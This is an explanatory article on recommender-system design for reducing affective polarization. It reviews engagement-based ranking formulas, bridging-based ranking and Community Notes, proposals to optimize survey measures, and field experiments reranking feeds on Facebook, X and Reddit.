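# Designing recommender systems to reduce polarization and conflict

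## Affective polarization and the aim of better conflict

A recommender system is software that selects and orders what each user sees, such as the posts in a social media feed. On most large platforms these systems favor posts that people are likely to react to, and hostile political posts draw a lot of reactions. Some researchers therefore propose designing them to make political conflict less hostile. Jonathan Stray, then a visiting scholar at the Center for Human-Compatible AI at UC Berkeley, made the case in *Designing Recommender Systems to Depolarize* (2021), which the journal First Monday published in 2022. The paper takes its goal from peacebuilding, the profession of helping divided societies reconcile by nonviolent means. Opponents would still fight over policy but stop treating each other as enemies, which is a more modest goal than agreement.

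### How a feed is ranked

A company that runs a social media platform wants its users to keep coming back, but nobody can measure how one post, shown at one moment, affects whether a person returns next year. Likes and comments arrive at once, for every post, so engineers use them as a stand-in. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan explained the method in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023). The software first cuts the available posts down to a few hundred candidates. For each candidate, a model trained on past behavior estimates the probability that this particular user will like it, share it, comment on it and so on. The system multiplies each probability (p) by a weight (w) that the engineers have set, and adds up the results:

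score = (w_like × p_like) + (w_share × p_share) + (w_comment × p_comment) + …

In engagement-based ranking, posts then appear roughly in order of score, with some adjustments, such as keeping one account from filling the feed.

A feed's ranking depends heavily on how much weight it gives each kind of engagement. In 2018 Facebook rebuilt its News Feed around a measure called "meaningful social interactions". *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal investigation based on internal documents, reported that a like earned one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned five, and a significant comment earned 30. In a hypothetical example, a holiday photograph has a 20 percent chance of a like from some user and a 1 percent chance of a significant comment, so it scores 0.20 + 0.30 = 0.50. A jibe at the other party has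 a 5 percent chance of a like and a 4 percent chance of a significant comment, so it scores 0.05 + 1.20 = 1.25. The jibe ranks higher, although the user is four times as likely to like the photograph. Facebook's real formula also adjusted for how close the user was to the poster, but the basic sum gives a friendly comment and a furious one the same number of points.

Twitter published its engagement weights in 2023. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*, Narayanan called this a first for a major platform. In May 2026, X, formerly Twitter, still described its final score as a weighted combination of predicted engagement.

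### Why divisive posts do well

In the fall of 2018 Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the publisher BuzzFeed, emailed a senior Facebook official to complain about the site's new ranking. BuzzFeed's most divisive posts were spreading furthest, Peretti wrote, and its staff felt pressure to produce bad material. One such post, a list titled "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying", drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed for publishing it or arguing with each other about race. News videos and articles on self-care had trouble spreading.

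BuzzFeed had a stake in the matter, since its traffic had fallen 13 percent in the first half of that year. But Facebook's own data scientists came to much the same view in the memos that Hagey and Horwitz reviewed, and political parties described the same pressure. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from an even mix of positive and negative to 80 percent negative, and blamed the change in ranking. The weights therefore affect which existing posts spread and also what gets written next, because people who track how their posts perform write more of whatever spread before.

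Engagement ranking seems to show users political content they do not want. Milli and colleagues compared Twitter's engagement ranking with a chronological feed in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025). The political tweets the ranking picked tended to be angrier and more hostile to the other side, and users were less likely to prefer them.

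Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, studied why a system that learns from people's behavior might drift away from what they care about. In September and October 2024, they had 715 American users of X install a browser extension that recorded two feeds: "Following", which holds posts from accounts the user follows, and "For You", which X's algorithm ranks. Participants also reported how much they cared about 19 basic values, such as tradition and caring, and a language model labeled the values each post expressed. The researchers could then work out which values made a post from a followed account more likely to reach the For You feed.

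They reported the match with each person's own values as a rank correlation, which runs from 1 (the same order of values) through 0 (no relation) to −1 (the reverse order). For the accounts people followed, the average was 0.30. For the posts that the algorithm amplified, it was −0.15. The results by party show where the two come apart:

| Match with the user's own values | Democrats | Republicans |
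|---|---|---|
| Posts the algorithm amplified | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Posts the user liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts the user reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts the user replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

Replies made up only 6.8 percent of engagement, but X has weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues suspect a loop in which someone replies to a post to object to it, and the algorithm counts the reply as interest and shows more posts of that kind.

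The researchers did not test the loop causally, and the evidence on replies is thin. The engagement data cover 961 labeled actions by 149 people, of which about 65 would be replies at a rate of 6.8 percent. In a replication, the figure for amplified posts stayed negative for Democrats but was slightly positive for Republicans, at 0.04. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), a summary from the university where much of the work took place, overstates the findings by reporting that users engage more with content they disagree with, since likes and reposts both followed people's values fairly well.

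X has also changed since 2024. Nikita Bier, the company's former head of product, responded to the study in a post quoted in 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). He confirmed that people who replied angrily to posts had been shown more posts like them. According to Bier, X had just boosted predicted replies to friends' posts fifteenfold, which cut "ragebait" by an order of magnitude.

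A post can clash with a user's values without being hostile to anyone, so the correlations provide little direct evidence about polarization. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026), an audit of X, provides more direct evidence. It found that the For You feed amplified toxic posts by 39 percent and polarizing posts by 32 percent relative to the Following feed. The feed amplified toxic posts by 80 percent for left-leaning users but had no significant effect for right-leaning users.

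### Disagreement and dislike

"Polarization" refers to at least two things that can change independently. Issue polarization is the distance between groups' policy positions. Affective polarization is dislike and distrust of people in the opposing political group. Neighbors who want very different tax rates may still look after each other's children, and people who agree on most policies may dislike each other too much to share a meal.

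Researchers often measure affective polarization with a feeling thermometer, a survey question that asks how warmly a person feels toward a group, from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Suppose Maria gives her own party 75 and the other party 20, a gap of 55. If she later gives the other party 30, the gap falls to 45, even if her policy views have not changed. The gap also falls to 45 if she instead lowers her own party's rating to 65, but then she likes the other party no better than before. A study that reports only the gap does not show which of these happened. In a published interview, *Can social media help depolarize divided nations?* (Hendrix, 2021), Stray said that affective polarization had been rising by about half a point a year over the past few decades.

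In *The Algorithmic Management of Polarization and Violence on Social Media* (2023), Stray, Ravi Iyer and Helena Puig Larrauri say that disagreement turns into dislike when people can no longer change what they think or say without losing relationships or an identity they depend on. An argument about a law can then become one about the kind of people who support it.

### What counts as better conflict

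Peacebuilders distinguish conflict resolution, which means trying to end a conflict, from conflict transformation, which means trying to change how people carry it on. John Paul Lederach, a scholar and practitioner in the field, is a standard source for the idea of transformation. In this view, conflict is a normal part of how societies change, and recurring conflict is a sign of deeper problems, including injustice. Stray gave Hendrix the example of democracy, in which people vote instead of fighting.

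Aiming for better conflict requires some account of which conflicts are bad. The social psychologist Morton Deutsch wrote in 1969 that destructive conflict tends to spread and escalate until it no longer depends on whatever started it. The parties turn from persuasion to threats, coercion and deception. Pressure to agree grows within each side, and leadership passes from conciliatory people to those organized for a fight. Constructive conflict stays focused on its subject, as when two parties share a goal but disagree about the method.

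The political theorist Chantal Mouffe instead distinguished conflicts by how each side regards the other. Enemies try to destroy each other, while adversaries fight to win but accept that their opponents have a right to fight too. Mouffe does not assume that the two sides share any goal, and she holds that democracy needs a choice between real alternatives. Stray, Iyer and Puig Larrauri combine these ideas, defining constructive conflict as conflict about issues between adversaries and destructive conflict as conflict between enemies who dislike and distrust each other.

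An angry but peaceful protest movement is hard to classify under these definitions. Suppose furious tenants march every week against a housing law, chant that the governing party has sold them out, and call a rent strike, but nobody gets hurt. The rent strike counts against them under Deutsch's markers because it works by pressure, but it counts in their favor that the dispute remains tied to the law and would probably end with its repeal. They easily pass Mouffe's test as long as they accept that supporters of the law may campaign and vote for it. They could well fail on a thermometer survey, however. If a season of marching lowers their rating of the governing party from 30 to 10, the gap widens by 20 points, and someone watching only that number would conclude that the protests had done damage.

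Mouffe's test handles the tenants best, because it depends on whether they treat their opponents as legitimate, not on how angry they are. It works less well when one side has already denied the other that legitimacy. If the governing party had taken away the tenants' right to vote, asking them to regard it as a respectable adversary would put the whole burden on the people it had wronged. Stray answers that a lasting peace has to address the underlying injustice, which peacebuilders call a "just peace". Stray, Iyer and Puig Larrauri want platforms to reward constructive means of conflict, whichever side uses them, without suppressing all conflict or ruling on who is right. Critics worry that such rewards would still quiet dissent.

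### The argument for intervening

Stray argues that affective polarization is harmful because it contributes to the erosion of democracy and the slide into violence. He concedes that social media is probably not its main cause at the level of whole countries, but argues that it can still be a useful place to intervene. The proposal requires that affective polarization be harmful and that changes to the feed can reduce that harm, whether or not the concession about causes is right. Dentists reason similarly about fluoride, since the water supply does not cause tooth decay but treating it reaches nearly everyone.

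The harm done by affective polarization is disputed. *Does Affective Polarization Undermine Democratic Norms or Accountability? Maybe Not* (2023), by David Broockman, Joshua Kalla and Sean Westwood, tested for it in five experiments. Earlier work had mostly shown that people who dislike the other party also differ in their political attitudes, which leaves open whether the dislike causes the difference. The researchers changed how participants felt about the other party and found that this affected their attitudes toward dealing with people from that party, but not their support for democratic norms or their willingness to hold their own party's politicians to account.

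It is fair to reply that a brief change of feeling in a survey is a poor model of decades of hardening, or that the danger comes more from politicians and small violent groups than from the average respondent, but neither point supplies the missing evidence. Stray, Iyer and Puig Larrauri note that conflict theorists regard rising polarization as a warning sign of armed conflict and democratic decline. But if it is only a symptom, narrowing the thermometer gap would not reduce the danger. The claim that polarization harms personal life is easier to defend. Stray also told Hendrix about broken families and people across the political spectrum who are afraid to say what they think, and the five experiments are not evidence against those harms. So far, there is better support for reducing polarization to help people get along than for reducing it to save democracy.

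Stray based the claim about causes partly on broad comparisons. In the United States, polarization has grown fastest among older people, who use the internet less, and many countries with heavy social media use have seen no rise in polarization. In Stray's view, the best causal evidence came from two experiments in which researchers asked people to stop using Facebook, but the experiments had opposite results.

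Hunt Allcott and colleagues (2020) had Americans deactivate their Facebook accounts for about a month before the 2018 midterm elections. Issue polarization fell slightly, as participants' positions on policy issues moved closer together, but the researchers found no statistically significant change in affective polarization, the kind Stray wants to reduce. Nejla Asimovic and colleagues (2021) ran their experiment in Bosnia and Herzegovina, during the week when the country remembers the genocide of the 1990s. They measured regard for other ethnic groups, which is much closer to affective polarization, and found lower regard among people who stayed off Facebook. Stray's explanation is that these people's offline circles were ethnically uniform, so Facebook had been giving them contact with other groups that they did not get elsewhere.

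The two findings do not strictly contradict each other, since they concern different attitudes, divisions and lengths of time. Together they show that using Facebook less does not always reduce polarization. Neither provides much evidence about ranking, because a person who deactivates an account loses friends' posts, groups and news along with the algorithm that orders them.

Stray, Iyer and Puig Larrauri point out that deactivation studies have a further limit, because someone who leaves Facebook for a month still lives among publishers, politicians and relatives who respond to what does well there. If BuzzFeed and the Polish party described their situation correctly, much of the effect reaches people who never open the app, and no deactivation study would detect it. This also weakens Stray's own evidence. Older Americans who avoid the internet still watch politicians who have learned what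 spreads on it, so their growing hostility doesn't rule out social media as a cause. The comparison between countries is less affected, because publishers and parties face the same incentives wherever people use the same platforms.

The Bosnian result gives some support to the remaining claim, that feeds are a useful place to intervene, since a week without Facebook was enough to shift how people felt about their neighbors. But taking a platform away is a much blunter intervention than reordering its posts. Stray told Hendrix in 2021 that he knew of no proposed ranking change that anyone had tried at scale, and that he doubted whether almost any of the specific ideas proposed at the time would work.

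## Proposed changes to what recommender systems show and reward

According to Stray, a platform can influence political conflict at three points. Moderation determines which posts stay on the site, ranking determines which of those posts each user sees, and the interface determines how posts look and what users can do with them. WhatsApp, for instance, changed its interface by repeatedly lowering the number of groups to which a user can forward a message at once, which sharply reduced the spread of inflammatory rumors. Most proposals concern ranking, which affects every post, while moderators act on very few.

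### The limits of moderation

Platforms have mostly responded to violent conflict by removing posts. Stray, Iyer and Puig Larrauri accept this may be necessary at the peak of violence, but they doubt it can help much before then, because only a small share of divisive material clearly breaks a rule. The speech that precedes violence often expresses fear rather than hatred. A stream of accurate reports about crimes by one ethnic group can turn neighbors against that group, and no platform could reasonably ban crime news.

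Moderators and moderation software also make more mistakes in some languages than in others, so when the two sides of a conflict speak different languages, one side will lose more legitimate posts. These removals can confirm that side's belief that the powerful are silencing it. Peacebuilders, by contrast, make sure that each party feels heard.

Some of this criticism also applies to ranking, because a system that downranks hostile posts has to recognize hostility and will also make more mistakes in some languages than in others. But wrongly downranking a post is less severe than wrongly removing it, because the post keeps some of its audience.

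### Showing people the other side

A familiar proposal is to increase exposure diversity, the range of viewpoints a user is shown. The software estimates each source's political leaning and ranks sources higher when they come from the side a user rarely sees. The proposal responds to the fear of "filter bubbles", in which people meet only opinions like their own. Stray, Iyer and Puig Larrauri think such bubbles are probably not what drives polarization for most users, but more contact with the other side could still help.

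Levy (2021), in *Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization*, tested a mild version of the idea on Facebook. In early 2018, a random group of American users was invited to subscribe to up to four liberal news outlets, such as MSNBC. Another group received the same offer for conservative outlets, such as Fox News, and a control group received no offer. About half of those invited subscribed to at least one outlet, and Facebook's algorithm then determined which of the outlets' posts they saw.

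Two months later, 17,635 participants answered a second survey. The thermometer gap was 0.58 degrees smaller among people offered the other side's outlets than among people offered their own side's. That is roughly how much Stray says the gap grows in a year. For those who subscribed because of the offer, Levy estimated the difference at 0.96 degrees. Political opinions did not measurably change.

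Levy compared people nudged toward opposing news with people nudged toward more news from their own side, so the result does not show how much opposing news improves on an ordinary feed. A comparison with the control group suggests that the opposing news accounted for most of the difference, but people in the control group were more likely to finish the study, which makes this finding less reliable. Levy also found that Facebook's algorithm showed people fewer posts from opposing outlets than from friendly ones, even after they had subscribed.

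However, Bail, Argyle and colleagues (2018) found in *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization* that seeing opposing views on Twitter made Republicans more conservative. They offered Democrats and Republicans $11 to follow an automated account for a month. It reposted 24 messages a day from politicians, opinion leaders, media organizations and nonprofit groups on the other side. Republicans who received the offer became more conservative by 0.12 points on a seven-point scale of policy views. The estimate rose to 0.60 for those who could answer every question about what the account had posted, but only 53 people did so. Democrats became slightly more liberal, but the change was not statistically significant.

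These two results mostly concern different outcomes, though *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* treats them as conflicting. Bail and colleagues measured issue polarization, while Levy found a fall in affective polarization. The studies overlap only on policy opinions, where Levy found no effect and Bail and colleagues found one among Republicans. The studies also used different material. Bail and colleagues point out that political elites are more polarized than ordinary voters, so their participants may have been reacting against elites as much as against liberal views.

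Later work makes a backlash look less likely. In *Exposure to Extremely Partisan News from the Other Political Side*, Casas and colleagues paid liberals to read sites such as Breitbart and conservatives to read sites such as Mother Jones, and found little sign that either group's views hardened. But the benefits also look small. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* reports that cutting like-minded content on Facebook by about a third during the 2020 election did not measurably change affective polarization.

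Stray proposes selecting for civility as well as diversity, so that people see the other side's civil arguments and not its insults. A conservative who reads a liberal's insult about conservatives mostly learns that liberals despise them, whereas a calm case for a liberal policy at least gives them an argument to disagree with. This is consistent with research on contact between groups, which finds that contact helps most when people meet as equals and have a common goal.

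The main weakness is that civility is a matter of tone. Software that detects insults will let polite contempt through and may penalize someone who is furious about a real injustice. Stray also warns that nobody had tested diversity-based methods at scale and that they may fail on real platforms, where the users and material keep changing.

### Giving less weight to ambiguous reactions

Stray, Iyer and Puig Larrauri think the best-supported change is to stop rewarding ambiguous reactions, such as comments, shares and time spent on a post, which can come from outrage as well as approval. On sensitive topics, the ranking formula could give these signals little or no weight.

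Facebook has tried this with political posts. In an August update to *Political Content in Feeds* (2021), the company announced tests that gave less weight to how likely someone was to comment on or share political content. The Washington Times (2023) reported that Facebook had made the change worldwide by July 2022. In the earlier example of the holiday photograph and the political jibe, the jibe outscored the photograph by 1.25 to 0.50 because a likely comment earned so many points. Without points for comments, the jibe scores 0.05, far below the photograph.

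Stray, Iyer and Puig Larrauri cite internal results showing that removing predicted comments and shares from the formula for political content cut anger reactions to it by more than half. Bullying, inaccurate information and graphic content also declined, while visits to Facebook fell by only 0.18 percent. Such a small loss weakens the argument that giving up engagement would do a platform too much harm.

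It is less clear that the change made political conflict better. Facebook made it because users wanted less politics in their feeds, and judged it a success because they saw less. People who see fewer political posts have fewer to be angry about, so anger reactions could halve even if the remaining posts were as hostile as before. An angry reaction also doesn't show how someone feels about the other party, since it might be to a flood or a court ruling.

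Facebook also tried demoting sensitive topics more harshly, then abandoned the approach. According to internal documents described by The Washington Times, views of content from publishers such as CNN and Fox News fell, complaints about misinformation grew, and an analysis concluded that heavy demotion came at a "high and inefficient cost". Conflict transformation requires people to argue about politics in better ways, which they cannot do if the feed hides politics.

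Adding a "respect" button could help a platform learn which arguments people respect even when they disagree, which likes mostly don't show. In a laboratory experiment in 2017, Stroud and colleagues gave people buttons labeled "like", "recommend" and "respect". People were more willing to "respect" than to "like" a comment they disagreed with. The signal would still depend on people pressing the button sincerely, and on a real platform they might come to use "respect" to cheer for their own side.

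Likes have a similar problem. Partisans often like insults aimed at the other party, and those likes reflect real approval. Removing comments from the formula does not solve this, because the approval comes from only one side.

### Rewarding approval from both sides

Bridging-based ranking orders items by approval from groups that usually disagree. *Bridging Systems* (Ovadya and Thorburn, 2023) describes several ways to do this. The simplest is to look for "diverse approval".

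Suppose 80 percent of a platform's users belong to political group A and 20 percent to political group B. Post X attacks group B, post Y makes a proposal with some appeal to both groups, and post Z describes a grievance of group B. The table shows the share of each group that likes each post and two possible scores for the post.

| Post | Liked by group A | Liked by group B | Average approval | Approval in the less favorable group |
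|---|---|---|---|---|
| X (attack on B) | 90% | 10% | 0.74 | 0.10 |
| Y (shared proposal) | 55% | 50% | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Z (grievance of B) | 20% | 95% | 0.35 | 0.20 |

The average counts every user equally, so post X scores (0.8 × 0.90) + (0.2 × 0.10) = 0.74 and comes first. Group A makes up 80% of users, so group B's opinion has little effect on the average. The last column scores each post by its approval in whichever group likes it less, which puts post Y first and post X last.

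Real feeds are personalized, which changes the comparison. An engagement-based system would predict what each user likes, so group A would see post X first and group B would see post Z first. Under bridging-based ranking, both groups would see post Y first. Bridging-based ranking therefore places the grievance higher than a simple average would, but no longer first for the people it concerns, which matters for dissent.

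A platform would probably combine the two kinds of score, and the weight it gave each would determine how much the ranking changed. For a typical member of group A, post X scores 0.90 for engagement and 0.10 for bridging, while post Y scores 0.55 for engagement and 0.50 for bridging. Post Y ranks above post X only if the bridging score gets more than about 47 percent of the weight. If it got 20 percent, the platform could truthfully say that it rewards bridging, but group A would still see the attack first.

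The main weakness is that both sides may approve of posts that have nothing to do with politics, such as puppy videos, or that are objectionable. For example, left and right may share a prejudice against a small minority, and a post expressing it would score well unless that minority is one of the groups being compared. Ovadya and Thorburn acknowledge both problems, and add that people could use fake accounts to imitate support from the other side and that bridging one division may deepen another.

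The best-known working example ranks notes about posts, not the posts themselves. On Twitter's Birdwatch, later renamed Community Notes, volunteers write notes that correct or add context to misleading tweets, and other volunteers rate how helpful the notes are. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, explain how the system decides which notes the public sees. It does not ask raters about their politics. It works out their viewpoints from their ratings, by fitting this equation:

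predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + (f_u × f_n)

An actual rating is 1 for "helpful" and 0 for "not helpful". The first term, μ, measures how likely raters are in general to call notes helpful. The second, i_u, measures how generous this user's ratings are. The last two, f_u and f_n, place the user and the note on a scale of viewpoints, so their product is positive when the two are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides. The remaining term, i_n, measures how helpful people find the note after the model has accounted for the other terms. In the 2022 version, the public saw a note only if i_n was at least 0.40.

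A simplified example shows how the equation separates quality from agreement. Let μ and i_u add up to 0.5 for every rater, and let viewpoints be +1 on the right and −1 on the left. If the right rates a note 1 and the left rates it 0, the model can fit both ratings with f_n at 0.5 and i_n at 0, since 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 and 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. The note then gets no credit for quality. If both sides rate it 1, viewpoint doesn't explain the ratings, so i_n has to be 0.5 and the public sees the note.

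A note that only the right has rated, and always as helpful, is harder to judge because its ratings would fit either explanation. The model penalizes large values of both numbers, but five times as heavily for i_n as for f_n. The exact fit with the smallest penalty sets i_n to about 0.08 and f_n to about 0.42, so the note stays hidden. To be shown, it needs support from the other side as well, however many people on one side praise it.

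Wojcik and colleagues, who worked at Twitter, compared this method with a simpler rule that selected any note with at least 84 percent "helpful" ratings. In a survey experiment in December 2021, people who saw notes chosen by the simpler rule were 22 percent less likely to agree with a misleading tweet than people who saw no note, and people who saw notes chosen by the new method were 41 percent less likely. Both parties also found the new method's notes more helpful, by about three percentage points among Democrats and ten among Republicans.

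The 41 percent figure is probably too high, because the researchers used the same survey to choose among their candidate algorithms. A new survey in April 2022 gave 26 percent, although it also included some notes that scored too low for public display. On Twitter itself, people who saw a note on a tweet were 25 to 34 percent less likely to like or retweet it.

These results show that software can, without knowing anyone's party, find material that people on both sides value. The researchers did not measure whether such material makes the two sides like each other better. Applying the method to a feed would also be harder, because raters of notes judge only whether a note is helpful, a fairly narrow question, while a like on a joke, a family photograph or a protest video can mean many things. The system also excludes raters whose judgments match its provisional verdicts less than 66 percent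 of the time. This and related filters removed about half of all raters, which may be tolerable for choosing fact-checks but would be hard to defend for deciding whose opinions count in a political feed.

### Measuring polarization directly

All these methods assume that certain posts or reactions are associated with better relations between groups. A platform could instead ask people how they feel about the other side. Stray proposes monitoring this continuously with measures such as the feeling thermometer, first to evaluate product changes and then possibly as part of the ranking system's objective.

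A platform can use the survey to check a new ranking, as it would test any other new feature. It gives one random group of users the new ranking, leaves another group with the old one, and surveys both some weeks later. If the thermometer gap has widened under the new ranking, the platform can drop or revise it.

Putting the survey into the ranking objective takes more steps, because nobody could answer a questionnaire after every post. Ovadya and Thorburn describe how a platform could link the answers of a small number of users to the posts they had recently seen and train a model to predict the answers of everyone else. The formula might then become:

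score = predicted engagement − w × predicted increase in the thermometer gap

Here w is the weight the company puts on avoiding polarization.

Stray suggested in 2021 that such a step might be necessary. A system that maximizes engagement does not account for anything missing from its objective, so if hostility produces even slightly more engagement, the system will tend to produce hostility. Checking new features would miss some of this, because a model that keeps learning from users can drift toward divisive posts even if no one launches a new feature.

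Two years later, Stray, Iyer and Puig Larrauri were more wary. They thought a flawed measure could still be useful, provided that platforms do not make it a strong target for the ranking system. A measure becomes less reliable once people or software try hard to improve it, a problem often called Goodhart's law. The thermometer gap usually gives some information about hostility, but it can be narrowed without reducing hostility, and a powerful optimizer will find ways to do that.

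Suppose the system can choose between two sets of posts. The first makes users 2 degrees warmer toward the other party. The second is full of scandals in users' own party and makes them 5 degrees cooler toward it. The system would choose the second set because it does more to narrow the gap between users' feelings toward the two parties, even though it doesn't make them like the other party any better. The system might also learn to show soothing posts shortly before a survey, or to drive away the angriest users, whose answers would then be missing from the average.

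People who use the gap only as a check are more likely to notice this, because they can look at the two thermometer readings separately and are comparing a few versions of a product, not billions of possible feeds. But this protection is only partial. A company that runs thousands of tests and keeps whatever narrows the gap is also optimizing the metric, just more slowly.

The two positions differ less than they seem to, since Stray said only that an objective might be needed and the later warning is about using one strongly. A platform could give predicted polarization a small weight in the formula and judge the outcome by other surveys whose results are kept out of the ranking system. Several measures would be safer than one. Ovadya and Thorburn mention an intervention that reduced partisan animosity but increased support for partisan violence. A platform that measured only with the thermometer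 would have counted it as a success.

The formula would also be hard to use in practice because it requires an estimate of the effect of every post it ranks. Levy found a difference of 0.58 degrees after two months of altered news, with a final survey of more than 17,000 people. A large platform can survey far more people, so it could plausibly detect the effect of a major change in ranking, but the effect of a single post would be far smaller.

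## Field experiments on reranked feeds

Researchers have now run several large tests of the kind that Stray found missing in 2021. Turning an algorithm off has not measurably reduced affective polarization, but two teams that targeted the tone or type of posts report small reductions.

### Turning the algorithm off

During the 2020 US election, academics worked with Meta to change what some Facebook and Instagram users saw. They published three of the main experiments in 2023. One replaced the usual ranking with a chronological feed, one removed reshared posts, and one reduced like-minded content on Facebook. None had a measurable effect on polarization, even though the chronological feed substantially changed the political content people saw and led them to use the platforms less.

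Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, ran a similar test without the platform's help. In the summer of 2023, they paid 4,965 American users of X to use either the algorithmic For You feed or the chronological Following feed for about seven weeks. Neither switching the algorithm on nor switching it off measurably changed affective polarization.

Policy views changed only among people who switched the algorithm on. Their views moved toward conservative positions by 0.12 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary. The algorithm had led these users to follow conservative activists. Gauthier and colleagues think this explains why switching the algorithm off did not change policy views, since people who leave the algorithmic feed still see the accounts they found through it. However, the people who switched it on and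 those who switched it off had chosen different feeds before the study, so they may also have differed in ways the researchers could not measure.

A null result from switching an algorithm off doesn't prove that the algorithm never had an effect. It is also weak evidence about other rankings. A chronological feed shows whatever the accounts a user follows have just posted, however hostile, and a feed with fewer like-minded sources may contain just as many insults. The null results do make it less likely that feeds could reduce dislike between parties just by showing fewer posts from like-minded sources or switching to chronological order.

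### Moving hostile posts up or down

In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) targeted partisan hostility. They built a browser extension that intercepted the For You feed on X and reordered it before the user saw it. A large language model scored the political posts for hostility, using a method that Chenyan Jia and colleagues had tried in the laboratory on a fixed feed.

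The model checked each post for eight attitudes: hostility toward the other party, a wish to keep away from its supporters, distrust of other people, rejection of cooperation between the parties, a biased reading of politically charged facts, and support for partisan violence, for breaking democratic rules, or for candidates who would break them. A post counted as hostile if it expressed at least four. For example, a post would qualify if it called the other party's voters evil, told readers to drop them as friends, rejected any compromise with them, and urged the president to ignore the courts. An insult to the other party would not usually be enough.

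The study had 1,256 participants and lasted ten days in the summer of 2024, with the feeds left alone for the first three. It consisted of two parallel experiments, each with its own control group. In one, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the feed, which cut exposure to them by 91 percent. In the other, it added hostile posts that matched the user's own politics, which raised exposure by 23 percent. The study's preprint, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), gives these changes in warmth toward the other party, in degrees on the feeling thermometer:

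| Experiment | When asked | Change in warmth | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer hostile posts | While scrolling | +3.24 | 1.21 to 5.27 |
| Fewer hostile posts | After the study | +2.11 | 0.15 to 4.06 |
| More hostile posts | While scrolling | −2.56 | −4.53 to −0.59 |
| More hostile posts | After the study | −2.48 | −4.79 to −0.17 |

The confidence intervals for the final survey barely exclude zero, so the lasting effects could be tiny or almost twice as large as the estimates. But the two experiments used different people and moved warmth in opposite directions, as the researchers had predicted, which makes a fluke less likely. Adding a few hostile posts had about as large an effect as removing nearly all of them, which is harder to explain. The added posts may have been unusually powerful, or the estimates may be too imprecise to compare.

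The researchers admitted only people whose feeds were at least 5 percent political, so the effect would probably be smaller for users who see less politics. They gave the final survey the day after the experiment ended, and Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello, a psychologist at the University of Toronto, told Scientific American that the effects might fade or build up over time (*Algorithms really do create political polarization*). Participants who saw fewer hostile posts reported less anger and sadness while scrolling, but the final survey showed no significant change in emotions.

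It is unclear whether the cleaner feed reduced engagement on X. The preprint reported no significant change in time spent, reposts or likes. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, a news report on the published study, reported that participants with cleaner feeds spent less time on X and liked fewer posts. Both accounts could be right if the reduction was small. In the preprint, participants with cleaner feeds liked 4.15 percent of posts, compared with 4.96 percent in the control group, but the difference was not statistically significant.

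### Five algorithms on three platforms

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran a larger and longer trial, reported in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. They tested five algorithms on Facebook, X and Reddit from September 2024 to February 2025. They chose three through a competition judged by academics and picked the other two themselves.

Those two reorder existing posts and comments without adding or removing any. They use software from Jigsaw, a Google unit that helped fund this part of the trial, to rate the tone of each text:

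- *Uprank Bridging* moves up items that show reasoning, compassion, curiosity, respect, shared interests or personal experience.
- *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* does the same and also moves down insults, threats, stereotyping, fearmongering and moral outrage.

The competition winners change which posts are in the feed:

- *Challenging Stereotypes* replaces the most political fifth of posts, mainly with ones that a language model has labeled ideologically surprising. One example given to the model was Texas producing more solar energy than California.
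- *Diverse Approval* replaces posts about political and social issues with ones that a language model expects both average Republicans and average Democrats to find valuable, interesting and engaging.
- *Add News* inserts posts from 95 reliable news outlets of varied political leanings, matched to topics the user has been seeing. These make up at most 15 percent of the feed.

Despite its name, Uprank Bridging rewards a constructive tone. Diverse Approval is closer to the bridging-based ranking that Ovadya and Thorburn describe, but it relies on a model's predictions of what each party would approve of, and the researchers did not systematically check those predictions.

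More than 250,000 people started screening, and the final sample was the 9,386 who completed a first survey and kept the browser extension for at least a week. The group sizes in the paper add up to 9,709, apparently because they include some people who had not completed the first survey. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one algorithm or to a control group with the platforms' normal ranking. They surveyed participants again just before the November election and just before the January inauguration.

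In the main analysis, which combined all five algorithms, an index of affective polarization based on the feeling thermometer and on how comfortable people were with friends from each party fell by 0.027 standard deviations, a very small change. If polarization followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen person with an altered feed would be less polarized than a randomly chosen person in the control group about 51 percent of the time. The thermometer gap, which averaged about 40 degrees, was 1.5 degrees smaller. The researchers equate this with undoing two and a half years of rising polarization, but that comparison mostly reflects how slowly average polarization has risen.

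The results for each algorithm were as follows, with the confidence intervals calculated from the published standard errors:

| Algorithm | Polarization (standard deviations) | 95% confidence interval | Reported experience (standard deviations) | Time on all three platforms (minutes a day) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.052 to 0.022 | −0.025 | −0.26 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042 | −0.075 to −0.009 | −0.016 | −0.06 |
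| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.057 to 0.017 | −0.064 | +0.06 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.046 to 0.024 | −0.010 | −0.30 |
| Add News | −0.044 | −0.077 to −0.011 | −0.068 | −0.03 |

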